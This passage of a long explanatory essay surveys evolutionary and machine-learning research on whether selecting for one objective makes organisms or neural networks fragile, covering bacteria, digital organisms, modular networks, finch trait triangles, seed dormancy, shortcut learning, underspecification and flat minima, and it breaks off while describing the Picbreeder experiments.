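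The clearest evidence of fragility in these lines comes from their growth at different temperatures. In *Evolution of Thermal Dependence of Growth Rate of Escherichia coli Populations*, Cooper, Bennett and Lenski (2001) measured growth rates at nine temperatures after the lines had spent 20,000 generations at 37°C. The lines grew faster than the ancestor at moderate temperatures but more slowly below about 20°C and above about 40°C. Most of the change came in the first 2,000 generations, before any line became a mutator. The mutators also declined no further than the other lines, and the paper concludes that trade-offs were the more likely cause. The problem with the plates does not affect this result, because the study measured growth directly. Like Muir's commercial hens in shared cages, the evolved bacteria did worse than their unselected ancestors once conditions changed enough.

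### What adaptation does to yeast

All of Lenski's populations began with nearly identical genes, so the losses they shared may partly reflect that strain. In *Genetic variation in adaptability and pleiotropy in budding yeast*, Jerison, Kryazhimskiy and colleagues (2017) crossed two distantly related strains of yeast to get genetically varied offspring, then measured how quickly 230 of them adapted to set conditions. An offspring's starting genes strongly affected how fast it adapted and changed the side effects of adaptation. The same selection can therefore leave one population more fragile than another, depending on their starting genes.

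Side effects can also stay hidden until conditions change a lot. In *Fitness variation across subtle environmental perturbations reveals local modularity and global pleiotropy of adaptation*, Kinsler, Geiler-Samerotte and Petrov (2020) measured how small changes in the environment affected the fitness of hundreds of yeast mutants that had adapted to scarce glucose, then worked out how many underlying traits were needed to explain the pattern. A few traits were enough to predict fitness close to the original conditions, but other traits that hardly mattered there could matter a great deal in distant environments. For example, two mutants might grow equally well in the original flask and in a slightly warmer one, but very differently in a salty one, so tests close to the original conditions would not reveal the difference.

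Adapting to one environment doesn't always reduce growth in others. *A high-resolution two-step evolution experiment in yeast reveals a shift from pleiotropic to modular adaptation* discusses an earlier experiment with scarce glucose in which 85% of the first useful mutations improved growth during both fermentation and respiration, which biologists regard as quite different processes. Later mutations were more specialised, as the title indicates. The bacteria followed a roughly similar pattern, with broad gains early and narrower or harmful changes later. Udekwu and Marx (2026), in *Does adaption require a complex symphony or just “three chords and the truth?”*, discuss newer yeast results in which growth across environments was fairly predictable, apparently because the successful mutations affected only a few underlying traits. Researchers may therefore be able to predict side effects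 from a strain's growth in several other environments, even though Leiby and Marx could not predict them from a map of the cell's chemistry.

### Survival of the flattest

In the mutator bacteria, mutations slowly destroyed whatever selection was not maintaining. Under a high enough mutation rate, selection can also favour organisms that mutations harm less. Wilke, Wang and colleagues showed this in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest* (2001), using short computer programs that copy themselves with occasional random errors and compete for processing time. They evolved each of 40 ancestors in two otherwise identical environments, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the program from the low-mutation environment copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart.

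Wilke and colleagues then made the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. As they raised the rate, the advantage switched to the slower program in every pair. The name "survival of the flattest" comes from picturing fitness as the height of a landscape in which neighbouring points are genomes that differ by one mutation. Caltech, where several of the researchers worked, describes the fast type as occupying a high, narrow peak and the slow type a lower, broader one. On the broad peak, a mutation usually leaves the organism almost as fit as before. Researchers look for a similar property, called flat minima, in neural networks.

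Suppose a fast type makes 3 copies of itself in each round and 90% of its possible mutations are fatal. A slow type makes 2 copies, but only 30% of its mutations are fatal, and mutations that are not fatal have no effect on either type. If each copy has *U* mutations on average, scattered at random, the chance that it has no fatal ones is e^(−*fU*), where *f* is the share of mutations that are fatal. A parent that makes *w* copies therefore leaves *w* × e^(−*fU*) living offspring per round:

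| Mutations per copy (*U*) | Offspring of the fast type | Offspring of the slow type |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.74 | 1.94 |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 1.72 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.10 |

The slow type has the advantage once *U* is above about 0.68. At one mutation per copy, if the two populations start equal, the slow type will outnumber the fast type by a factor of seven after ten rounds. At two mutations per copy, the fast type leaves fewer than one living offspring per parent, so it would die out even without a competitor.

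Selection in this example acts only on how many living offspring a parent leaves, and mutation makes that number depend on robustness as well as speed. Its logarithm is ln *w* − *fU*, which resembles the weighted sums from earlier sections, with speed and the share of fatal mutations as its two parts. The weight is the mutation rate, not a designer's choice. Robustness therefore has almost no effect on offspring number when copying is almost perfect, and a larger effect when copying is noisier. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* makes a similar point about terminology, arguing that robustness to mutation is a component of fitness and that at high mutation rates the fittest type may be the fittest because it is the flattest.

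Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the competitions between the 12 pairs. They confirmed the switch under the original conditions, but found that it depended on how each competition started. In the original experiments, every run for a given pair began with the same priorities for processing time. When these priorities were randomised, one pair showed no clear pattern, and most of the others switched at a higher mutation rate. With the original population size, the average switch point rose from about 1.4 mutations per copy to about 2.0. Comas and colleagues were interested in RNA viruses, which mutate very fast but usually at about one mutation per copy or less. If the digital results apply directly to these viruses, they may not mutate fast enough for the effect to appear, though Comas and colleagues question whether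 such a direct comparison is valid. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* notes that researchers later followed up the digital experiments with real viruses that infect bacteria.

The same tendency appears in experiments that do not compete two chosen types against each other. In *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms*, Edlund and Adami followed digital organisms as they adapted to a high mutation rate. The average mutation became less harmful, until in many cases up to 30% of mutations had no effect. On average, the effects of separate mutations also became independent of one another, which Edlund and Adami interpret as a loosening of the links between vital sections of the genome. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* reports a similar change in neural networks that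 copy themselves with errors. Fatal mutations became rarer, while harmless or slightly harmful ones became more common.

This robustness is limited to the kind of disturbance that produced it. A program that evolved to survive copying errors has not been selected to handle a new task or a shortage of processing time. The robust programs also replicate more slowly, so they lose to faster ones when there is little mutation.

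### Goals that switch

Kashtan and Alon evolved simulated logic circuits and small neural networks towards a goal that changed every so often, with the old and new goals sharing some sub-problems. One task used an artificial retina with eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and certain patterns on each side counted as objects. The network had to output "true" only if there was an object on both sides under one goal, and if there was an object on either side under the other.

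Both goals require the network to detect objects on the left and on the right. A modular network has clusters that are densely connected inside and sparsely connected to each other. If one cluster handles each side, only the last step, which combines the two results, has to change when the goal changes. If the network mixes all eight pixels from the start, a change that fixes one answer may spoil several others. Networks evolved under switching goals became modular and adapted quickly to new goals, whereas networks evolved under a fixed goal did neither.

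Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007), in *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, counted how many generations an initially random population needed to reach a given goal. In certain cases, populations whose goals kept changing reached it dramatically faster than populations with a fixed goal. The speedup was greater for harder goals. Kashtan and colleagues suggest that a change of goal pushes the population off a local peak, where every small change makes a network worse even though a much better design exists further away. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, later built a model simple enough to solve with equations, which suggests a mechanism for the speedup.

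Shared sub-problems appear to matter more for the evolution of modularity than change itself. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulated hosts and parasites that evolve against each other, so that each side's target keeps shifting. Their gene networks did not become modular under any settings, even when only half of the target was involved in the contest. Instead, they became more sensitive to mutation, which helps an organism that must keep changing but is the opposite of robustness.

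Networks can also evolve under several goals at once, rather than switching between them. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, required a gene network to acquire a new pattern of activity while keeping an old one, much as the same genome has to produce both skin and liver. They argue that modules evolve because they stop the two patterns from interfering with each other. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity in gene regulatory networks* reports that adding a second pattern raised the average standardised modularity score from −0.16 to 2.46. The increase was larger in networks with fewer connections, and random disturbances to the networks' starting states also contributed to it.

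### Adding a cost for connections

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) kept the goal fixed and added a second objective, low connection cost. An animal has to build its neural connections, maintain them and supply them with energy, and the researchers asked whether selection for low connection cost would produce modules as a by-product. They evolved populations of 1,000 networks on the retina task for 25,000 generations, selecting for correct answers alone in 50 trials and for both correct answers and low connection cost in another 50.

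Clune and colleagues compared networks by Pareto dominance rather than combining accuracy and connection cost into one score. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. To make accuracy more important, they ignored connection cost in a random three quarters of comparisons. Changing this fraction made little difference to the results.

Each network's modularity score was the share of its connections that stay inside a module minus the share expected by chance, with the modules chosen to make the score as high as possible. A network of two equal halves with no connections between them would score 0.5.

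| Median result | Accuracy alone | Accuracy and low connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Share of answers correct | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

Networks evolved with the extra objective thus did better on the original one as well. A search for accuracy alone could have found the same networks. However, Clune and colleagues mapped the accurate networks and found them at many levels of cost and modularity, so selection for accuracy alone did not favour the modular ones. Selecting for low cost as well moved populations towards small, modular networks, which have fewer connections to get right. When comparing adaptation speeds, Clune and colleagues used only networks that had already reached perfect accuracy, so the difference does not simply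 reflect lower starting accuracy.

In a control experiment, Clune and colleagues replaced the connection cost with a random number for each network and selected for high numbers. Networks with a real connection cost, based on either the length or the number of connections, were significantly more accurate and more modular than the controls. Both treatments had the same number of objectives, so the benefit came from what the second objective measured, not merely from adding one. Breeders would call the modularity a useful correlated response to selection for shorter or fewer connections.

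Another control ruled out mutation bias as the explanation. Without selection on connection cost, networks did not become sparse and modular even when mutation was ten times as likely to remove connections as to add them. Combining connection costs with switching goals made networks more modular than either did alone. In similar simulations, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*) found that a connection cost also arranges modules into a hierarchy, and that hierarchy speeds up adaptation even after accounting for modularity.

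Clune and colleagues suggest that mutations do less harm in a modular network because the damage stays inside one module, but they did not measure robustness, for example by deleting connections or scrambling pixels. Fast adaptation is different from robustness. A network that is perfect at detecting objects on both sides gives the wrong answer under the new goal whenever only one side has an object. If its descendants fix this in three generations, the lineage has recovered quickly, but the original network still failed. A population of networks can fail and try again, but a single system already in use may not be able to.

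### What produced robustness in each experiment

| Experiment | Main cause | Result | Kind of robustness tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* at a constant 37°C | Adaptation to one temperature, probably through trade-offs | Slower growth in heat and cold than the ancestor | Changed environment, which got worse |
| *E. coli* mutators on glucose | Accumulated mutations in genes they did not need | Slower growth on most other foods | Changed environment, which got worse |
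| Digital organisms with frequent mutations | Noise | Slower copying, but less harm from mutations | Internal damage, which improved |
| Hosts and parasites with shifting targets | Variation in conditions | Greater sensitivity to mutation | Internal damage, which got worse |
| Networks with switching goals | Variation in conditions, with shared sub-problems | More modules and faster adaptation | None |
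| Networks with a connection cost | A second objective | More modules and faster adaptation | None |

Of these experiments, only those with noise measured robustness and found an increase, and they kept a single objective. The disturbance was present throughout, so organisms that could not cope with it left fewer offspring. The bacteria evolved at a constant temperature, so selection did not maintain their ability to cope with heat or cold. Similarly, the town that divides its budget between floods and fires is well protected only against the hazards it plans for.

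Variation in conditions had opposite effects depending on what varied. Networks evolved reusable structure when successive goals shared sub-problems, but evolved sensitivity when an opponent set the target. Variation can also favour organisms that hedge against bad years, though none of these experiments tested that. Adding the objective of minimising wiring worked in Clune and colleagues' networks because less wiring happens to go with modularity. It improved accuracy and the speed of adaptation.

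None of the experiments tested robustness to an error in the objective. The researchers scored the networks on the task they wanted solved, and the bacteria's growth was not a proxy for any other intended goal.

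## Trade-offs and hedging in wild organisms

Breeders can look up what they selected for, and Clune and colleagues chose the objectives for their simulated networks. Nobody set an objective for wild finches or desert flowers, so biologists have to infer what selection favoured, usually by comparing species, but several different histories can lead to the same pattern.

### Triangles of traits

No beak is best for both sipping nectar and cracking hard seeds. Shoval and colleagues (2012), in *Evolutionary Trade-Offs, Pareto Optimality, and the Geometry of Phenotype Space*, worked out how such trade-offs should limit the range of body shapes in nature. They treat each measured trait as a coordinate, so a bird with five measurements is a point in a five-dimensional space. In their model, each task has one best point, called its archetype, and performance falls with distance from it. Fitness can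 be any function that rises with performance at every task.

Suppose there are two tasks, with archetypes at (0, 0) and (10, 0). An animal at (4, 3) is 5 units from the first archetype and 6.7 from the second. An animal at (4, 0) is 4 units from the first and 6 from the second, so it is better at both tasks. Likewise, for any point off the line between the archetypes, some point on the line is better at both tasks. Given enough time and genetic variation, selection should leave only animals on that line, which is the Pareto front. An animal's place on the line depends on how much each task matters in its habitat. Three tasks give a triangle and four a tetrahedron, and these shapes are called polytopes. The corners are specialists, and every other point on the front is a weighted average of them. Sheftel, Shoval and colleagues (2013), in *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype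 space*, found that more general assumptions about performance usually bend the edges slightly but keep the simple shape.

Shoval and colleagues give the example of Darwin's ground finches, measured on five beak and body traits. Two combinations of these traits, roughly body size and beak shape, account for 99% of the variation, so the measurements lie almost on a plane, where they fill a triangle. The cactus finch, which probes for insects and nectar with its long beak, is near one corner. The large ground finch, which crushes big, hard seeds, is near another, and the small ground finch, which eats small, soft seeds, is near the third.

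To test whether the triangle could have arisen by chance, Shoval and colleagues divided the area of the smallest triangle that encloses the data by the area of the tightest outline around the data. This ratio is 1 for a perfect triangle and 2 for points that fill a square. They then shuffled each trait separately among the birds 10,000 times and recalculated the ratio each time. Fewer than one shuffled set in 10,000 fitted a triangle as well as the real data did.

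Even if the triangle is real, it doesn't show which finches would survive a drought or the loss of a food plant. Generalists in the middle of the triangle might cope better when one food disappears, but Shoval and colleagues did not measure that. In their account, each population has a single fitness to which performance at the various tasks contributes, so it doesn't compare optimising one objective with optimising many.

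### The dispute over shared ancestry

Shuffling traits among animals treats every animal as independent, but related animals resemble each other. If one species split into three long ago, and each branch later split into dozens more, the descendants' traits could form three clusters, and therefore a triangle, even without selection.

Sun and Zhang (2021), in *Rampant False Detection of Adaptive Phenotypic Optimization by ParTI-Based Pareto Front Inference*, measured how often this happens with ParTI, a program that Shoval's group later developed to look for such shapes. In each of 100 runs, they simulated 100 traits drifting at random along a different family tree of 100 species. ParTI reported a significant Pareto front in 75 of the runs. When all the species were equally related to one another, it reported none. Researchers often check a ParTI result by looking for features that are unusually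 common near each corner, such as a particular diet. In 72 of the 75 false cases, every corner had distinctive features, although these had also evolved at random.

ParTI also leaves many choices to its users, such as which traits to drop before the analysis. Sun and Zhang generated random data for 1,000 unrelated individuals and got a false front 4% of the time with one fixed procedure. When they tried ten cutoffs for dropping traits, which meant 40 analyses per data set, 81% of the data sets gave at least one significant result. This is close to the 80% expected from 40 independent tests with a 4% error rate each.

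A more basic problem with the finch data is that they come from only six species. Birds of the same species are not independent of each other, so there are at most six data points. Shoval and colleagues answered an early version of this objection by showing that the real measurements lie closer to a plane than shuffled ones do. Sun and Zhang reply that almost any biological data would pass that test, because an organism's traits are nearly always correlated.

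Shoval's group rejected the criticisms as baseless. *Controls for Phylogeny and Robust Analysis in Pareto Task Inference* (Adler, Tendler and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test that swaps traits only between species with the same immediate ancestor, which preserves the family structure. Two earlier triangles passed the test. One, from *The Mass-Longevity Triangle* (Szekely, Korem and colleagues, 2015), appears when body mass is plotted against lifespan for 2,105 warm-blooded species, with bats, shrews and whales near the corners. Its P-value was 0.024, meaning that 2.4% of the shuffled data sets fitted a triangle at least as well. The other, from the shells of ammonites, extinct relatives of squid, had a P-value of 0.012. Adler and colleagues also say that their group prepared data in standard ways and published only results that held up under alternative choices. They reported no new result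 for the finches.

The flipping t-ratio test, a rival test that also takes ancestry into account, found no significant front in the finches, mammals or ammonites. Adler and colleagues object that it compares the real data with absurd data, because the triangles it generated from the ammonite data were on average 13 times as large as the real one.

The ammonites are the best evidence for the theory. Mass extinctions 359 and 252 million years ago left only five and two genera alive, respectively, and each time the survivors' descendants spread out to fill statistically the same triangle. Shared ancestry doesn't easily explain this, but limits on how a shell can grow might, and Shoval and colleagues accept that such shapes could have causes other than trade-offs between tasks. They suggest measuring performance directly. If a finch from the middle of the triangle cracked hard seeds better than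 one near the hard-seed corner, the theory would be wrong about finches, or at least about their tasks. *ParTIpy*, a newer program for the same analysis, is based on the assumption that evolution drives organisms towards Pareto optimality, so finding a triangle with it does not establish that they reached it.

### Long-run growth

Species also have to survive changing conditions from year to year. Suppose wet and dry years are equally common. One type of plant leaves 3 offspring in a wet year and 0.2 in a dry year, an average of 1.6. Another leaves 1.5 and 0.9, an average of 1.2. The second type does better despite its lower average, because populations grow by multiplication. After one wet year and one dry year, the first type has 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 times its original numbers and the second has 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 times. The average growth factor per year is the geometric mean, here the square root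 of each product, which is 0.77 for the first type and 1.16 for the second. If each starts with 1,000 plants, then after ten wet and ten dry years the first type is down to 6 and the second has reached about 20,000.

The average of 1.6 is correct but misleading. The expected number of plants of the first type after 20 years is about 12 million. Almost all of that comes from extremely rare sequences of weather in which nearly every year is wet, and in a typical sequence the type declines towards extinction.

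If a share *pᵢ* of years are of kind *i*, and the population multiplies by *λᵢ* in such a year, its long-run growth rate is

Σ *pᵢ* ln *λᵢ*

The long-run growth rate is a weighted sum of logarithms, where the weights are how often each kind of year occurs. A type that leaves no offspring in one kind of year has a growth rate of minus infinity, however well it does in the others. Biologists call a strategy bet hedging if it lowers the average number of offspring but raises the geometric mean. Such a strategy is an advantage only if bad years are common or severe enough. In this example, the first type would outgrow the second if more than about 68% of years were wet.

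### Seeds that stay in the ground

Annual plants die after one season, but they can hedge by leaving some of their seeds dormant in the soil. Siegmund, Moeller and colleagues (2023), in *Bet Hedging Is Not Sufficient to Explain Germination Patterns of a Winter Annual Plant*, give an equation for the yearly growth of such a population, which in simplified form is

*λ* = *gY* + (1 − *g*)*s*

Here *g* is the fraction of seeds that germinate, *Y* is the number of surviving new seeds that each germinated seed produces, and *s* is the fraction of dormant seeds that survive until the next year. Suppose *Y* is 4 in wet years and 0 in dry years, the two are equally common, and *s* is 0.9:

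| Fraction that germinates | Growth in a wet year | Growth in a dry year | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.35 | 1.99 | 0.59 | 1.29 | 1.08 |
| 0.8 | 3.38 | 0.18 | 1.78 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

The average is highest when every seed germinates, but then the population dies out in the first dry year. The population does best in the long run when about 35% of seeds germinate.

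If real plants hedge in this way, species with more erratic reproduction should germinate a smaller share of their seeds. Venable (2007), in *Bet Hedging in a Guild of Desert Annuals*, tested this with 22 years of records on ten species. Venable measured each species' reproductive success each year as the share of seedlings that survived to reproduce, multiplied by the number of seeds per survivor. The species whose reproductive success varied most from year to year had lower average germination fractions. They also tended to be the species whose reproduction depended most on growing-season rainfall. Earlier work had mostly lacked long records of how much reproduction varies in the plants' natural habitats, and Venable considered this a definitive test.

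The test supports the predicted ranking of species, but it doesn't show that each species germinates at its optimal rate. Seeds may also stay dormant because they respond to cues about the coming season. Gremer, Kimball and Venable (2016) distinguish this strategy from hedging in *Within- and among-year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*, although a plant can combine the two.

Siegmund and colleagues made the more demanding comparison, between observed germination fractions and those their model predicted would be best. They followed 20 populations of a Californian wildflower, *Clarkia xantiana*, for 15 years and buried bags of seeds to measure survival underground. Dormancy raised long-run growth in only seven of the populations. The predicted best fractions were two to five times the observed ones, and seeds from populations with riskier reproduction did not germinate less. Hedging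 therefore cannot fully explain why so many of these seeds stay dormant. However, rare disasters make the comparison difficult, because a 15-year study has a 74% chance of missing a disaster that strikes once in 50 years on average, and one year of total failure is enough to wipe out a population with no seeds in reserve.

Where hedging does explain dormancy, it contradicts the claim that maximising one objective produces fragility. Long-run growth is a single objective, and the plants that maximise it are those that can survive dry years. Treating wet-year and dry-year success as two objectives would not by itself protect the population, since a breeder who selected for the highest average of the two would end up with plants whose seeds all germinate. Maximising long-run growth protects the population because it depends on the logarithm of each year's growth, so a disastrous year lowers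 it by more than a good year can raise it.

This protection covers only the kind of variation the plants have adapted to. *Shifting Precipitation Regimes Influence Optimal Germination Strategies and Population Dynamics in Bet-hedging Desert Annuals* (Cuello, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025) used long-term data on ten annual species from the Sonoran Desert to model the effects of changes in rainfall. In the model, populations shrank when rainfall became more variable, and shrank more when there was less rain overall. Allowing each species to switch instantly to its best germination fraction helped only slightly, and only when the change in rainfall was small or moderate. The simplified equation gives a similar result. If wet years yield 3 seeds instead of 4, the geometric mean with 35% germination falls from 1.08 to 0.978. Switching to the new best fraction, 29%, raises it only to 0.982, so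 the population still declines.

Species whose dormant seeds survived well were among the most resilient in the model. Ortiz-Ross (2025) notes in *Weather the storm by spreading your investments* that the value of a hedge depends on how much safety it provides. If *s* were 0.5 instead of 0.9 in the original example, the population would die out at any germination fraction.

### The missing species

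A desert plant whose seeds all germinated at once would probably have died out before anybody could study it. Comparisons of living species therefore miss many of the fragile ones, a problem called survivorship bias. Suppose selection produces 100 robust species and 100 fragile ones, with extinction rates of 0.05 and 0.5 per species per million years. After five million years, about 78 robust species and 8 fragile ones remain. A biologist who sampled only the survivors might conclude that selection rarely produces fragile species, although half of the original species were fragile.

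Fossils can recover some of the missing cases. Ostracods are tiny crustaceans with hinged shells, and in one group the males have longer shells than the females, to make room for a large sperm pump. Fossil shells can therefore be used to estimate how much the males of an extinct species invested in reproduction. *High Male Sexual Investment As a Driver of Extinction in Fossil Ostracods* (Martins, Puckett and colleagues, 2018) compared species from the Late Cretaceous. According to Nature Asia's summary, the sample was 93 species from eastern Mississippi, between about 66 and 84 million years ago. The species with the highest male investment had an estimated extinction rate ten times that of the species with the lowest.

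A bigger sperm pump can help a male leave more offspring than his rivals even if it makes his species more likely to die out. Muir's commercial hens, which laid well but harmed their cage mates, are a similar case on a smaller scale. The ostracod result is a correlation, so some other feature of the species with large males may have made them vulnerable. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether competition for mates makes extinction more or less likely, but they looked at living species and so had to use indirect signs of extinction risk.

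## Neural-network experiments with one task and with several

Developers choose a neural network's loss, so they know what it was selected for. They can also train dozens of copies, change one thing at a time and test every copy in conditions absent from training. Experiments on networks are therefore the most direct test of whether one objective produces fragility and several produce robustness.

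### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a rule that works on test examples similar to the training data but fails on examples that differ from it systematically. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to use position. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all gave correct answers in training, so the training pictures did not indicate which rule the researchers intended.

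Networks also take shortcuts outside toy examples. One network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well from how common it was there. Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls but were smelling the paint.

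These researchers scored their networks on the right task, unlike the head teacher who left music out of the proxy. But their examples didn't separate the task from things that usually went with it.

Geirhos and colleagues reported that image networks rely heavily on texture, classifying a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. But in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed shape, texture and colour cues from images in a controlled way and found that these networks depend mainly on local shapes. Newer designs and training methods greatly reduce this dependence. Image networks do not all rely on the same shortcut, as those for medical images relied more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

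Models still rely on shortcuts. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models that learn by matching images to captions. One test used composite pictures of city cars and country cars, each with a city or country background and an added object such as a traffic light or a cow. A model's score was its accuracy on whichever of the eight combinations it classified least accurately. Two models that each classified 83% of ordinary photographs correctly scored 86% and 31% on this test.

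Making models bigger did not help much. In comparisons where only size varied, larger models scored an average of 2.6 percentage points higher on ordinary photographs and 4.2 points lower on the car test, although individual car-test scores were about as likely to rise as to fall. Better training data helped. Models trained on about two billion carefully filtered images averaged 79% on the car test, against 54% for models trained on a similar number of unfiltered ones. Differences in the models' design could explain some of that gap, but comparisons that held design fixed also tended to favour filtered data. Models can also be trained directly against shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that training large vision-language models on artificial examples of misleading cues helped them resist other misleading cues they had not seen, but lowered their overall performance.

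### Equal scores, different failures

Sometimes a shortcut is needed for the best possible score. Doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions that they think are cancerous, so a network that ignores the ink will do worse on pictures from their clinics. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that two networks trained in the same way often fail in different ways, which we wouldn't expect if all failures were like this. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on ordinary test data.

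In a simple epidemic model, infections early in an outbreak grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each case infects per day and D is the number of days a case stays infectious. Suppose the observed growth rate is 0.2 per day. Then β = 0.3 with D = 10 fits the early data as well as β = 0.7 with D = 2. But with the first pair of values, 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second, less than 5%. Both pairs give the same error on the early data, so a forecast made by minimising that error depends on where the search for β and D started.

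D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training. They also trained 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, from a shared starting point that had already learned from a much bigger image collection. They tested all the copies on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, on distorted versions of them, and on photographs of objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

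| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Unusual settings | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images did little to predict its score on distorted ones. But the differences between copies were far smaller than the drop they shared. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's score by 56 percentage points, so picking the best seed would recover only a small part of the loss.

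The pattern also appeared in systems closer to practical use. Ten copies of a network that diagnoses eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera absent from training. Copies of the language model BERT scored similarly, between 0.87 and 0.90, at judging whether two sentences have similar meanings. But the correlation between their gender associations for various jobs and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

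Underspecification is a more hopeful explanation of fragility than the theory of omission. In the school's timetable, more music meant less maths once the hours ran out, but when many networks tie on the main objective, a second objective or an extra test could select a more robust one without lowering the main score. D'Amour and colleagues think this is often possible. Clune and colleagues' connection cost worked in a similar way, by favouring modular networks among the accurate ones. This approach still requires someone to know what the extra objective should measure.

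Researchers have since repeated this kind of experiment with language models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new training runs, with nine new seeds at each of five model sizes, to help others study the effect of seeds. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much models trained with different seeds disagree about the next word. The models' predictions converged early in training and then diverged. Larger models later converged again, but smaller ones did not. Convergence was also slower and less reliable for rare words than for common ones. Scale may therefore reduce underspecification in ordinary text, but it may not do so under stress, since D'Amour and colleagues' image networks agreed closely on ordinary photographs and still differed under stress.

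### Flat minima

Noise in training may affect which of several solutions with similar losses the network reaches. At each step, the training program usually estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples, which makes the parameters jitter as they move towards lower loss. A minimum is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. For one parameter, random jitter with standard deviation σ adds about ½*c*σ² to the average loss, where *c* is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises around the minimum.

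Suppose a sharp minimum has a loss of 0 and a curvature of 100, while a flat one has a loss of 0.05 and a curvature of 1. The sharp minimum is better without jitter, but when jitter is added with σ at 0.1, its average loss rises to 0.5, while the flat one's rises only to 0.055. Noisy training should therefore tend to leave sharp minima and stay in flat ones, much as frequent mutations favoured the flattest digital organisms.

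Many researchers have hoped that networks in flat minima also do better on new data. New examples change the loss slightly, which moves the bottom of the valley, but a network in a wide valley should still be close to it. In support of this, Keskar and colleagues reported in 2016 that networks trained on large batches, which give less noisy estimates of the slope, ended up in sharper minima and did worse on new examples. In 2020, Foret and colleagues trained networks to minimise the highest loss in a small neighbourhood around their current parameters, and accuracy on new images improved. Their method is a form of worst-case optimisation with a single objective.

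The main objection is that sharpness can differ between two sets of weights that give the same outputs. Suppose a network multiplies its input by *a*, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies by *b*. For positive inputs the output is *ab* times the input, so *a* = 1 with *b* = 1 gives the same outputs as *a* = 10 with *b* = 0.1. But if *b* rises by 0.1, the first version's output rises by 10% and the second version's doubles. The second version is much sharper, even though both must do equally well on any new data. Dinh and colleagues made this argument in 2017 for the kinds of networks used in practice.

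Andriushchenko and colleagues measured sharpness in ways that account for such rescaling in a range of modern networks in 2023. Sharpness did not predict performance on new data well, and was more closely related to training settings such as the step size. In several cases, sharper networks did better on data that differed from the training set. Flatness is therefore a form of robustness to small internal changes, but weak evidence of robustness to a changed environment. Training noise comes from reshuffling the examples developers already have, which doesn't add data from new settings, such as another hospital.

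### Networks that people bred

Two networks with identical outputs can also react very differently to changes in their parameters. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures, with networks trained to copy those pictures.

Each Picbreeder network draws a single image. It takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre as inputs and outputs that pixel's colour. Users picked the images they liked from a set of 15, and the program mutated and combined the networks that drew them. Users could publish the results for others to continue breeding. There was no overall target, and many of the best pictures came from ancestors that looked nothing like them. Kumar and colleagues took three of these networks, which drew a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They then used gradient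 training to teach new networks, with the same number of layers and units but random initial weights, to produce pictures that looked the same as the originals.

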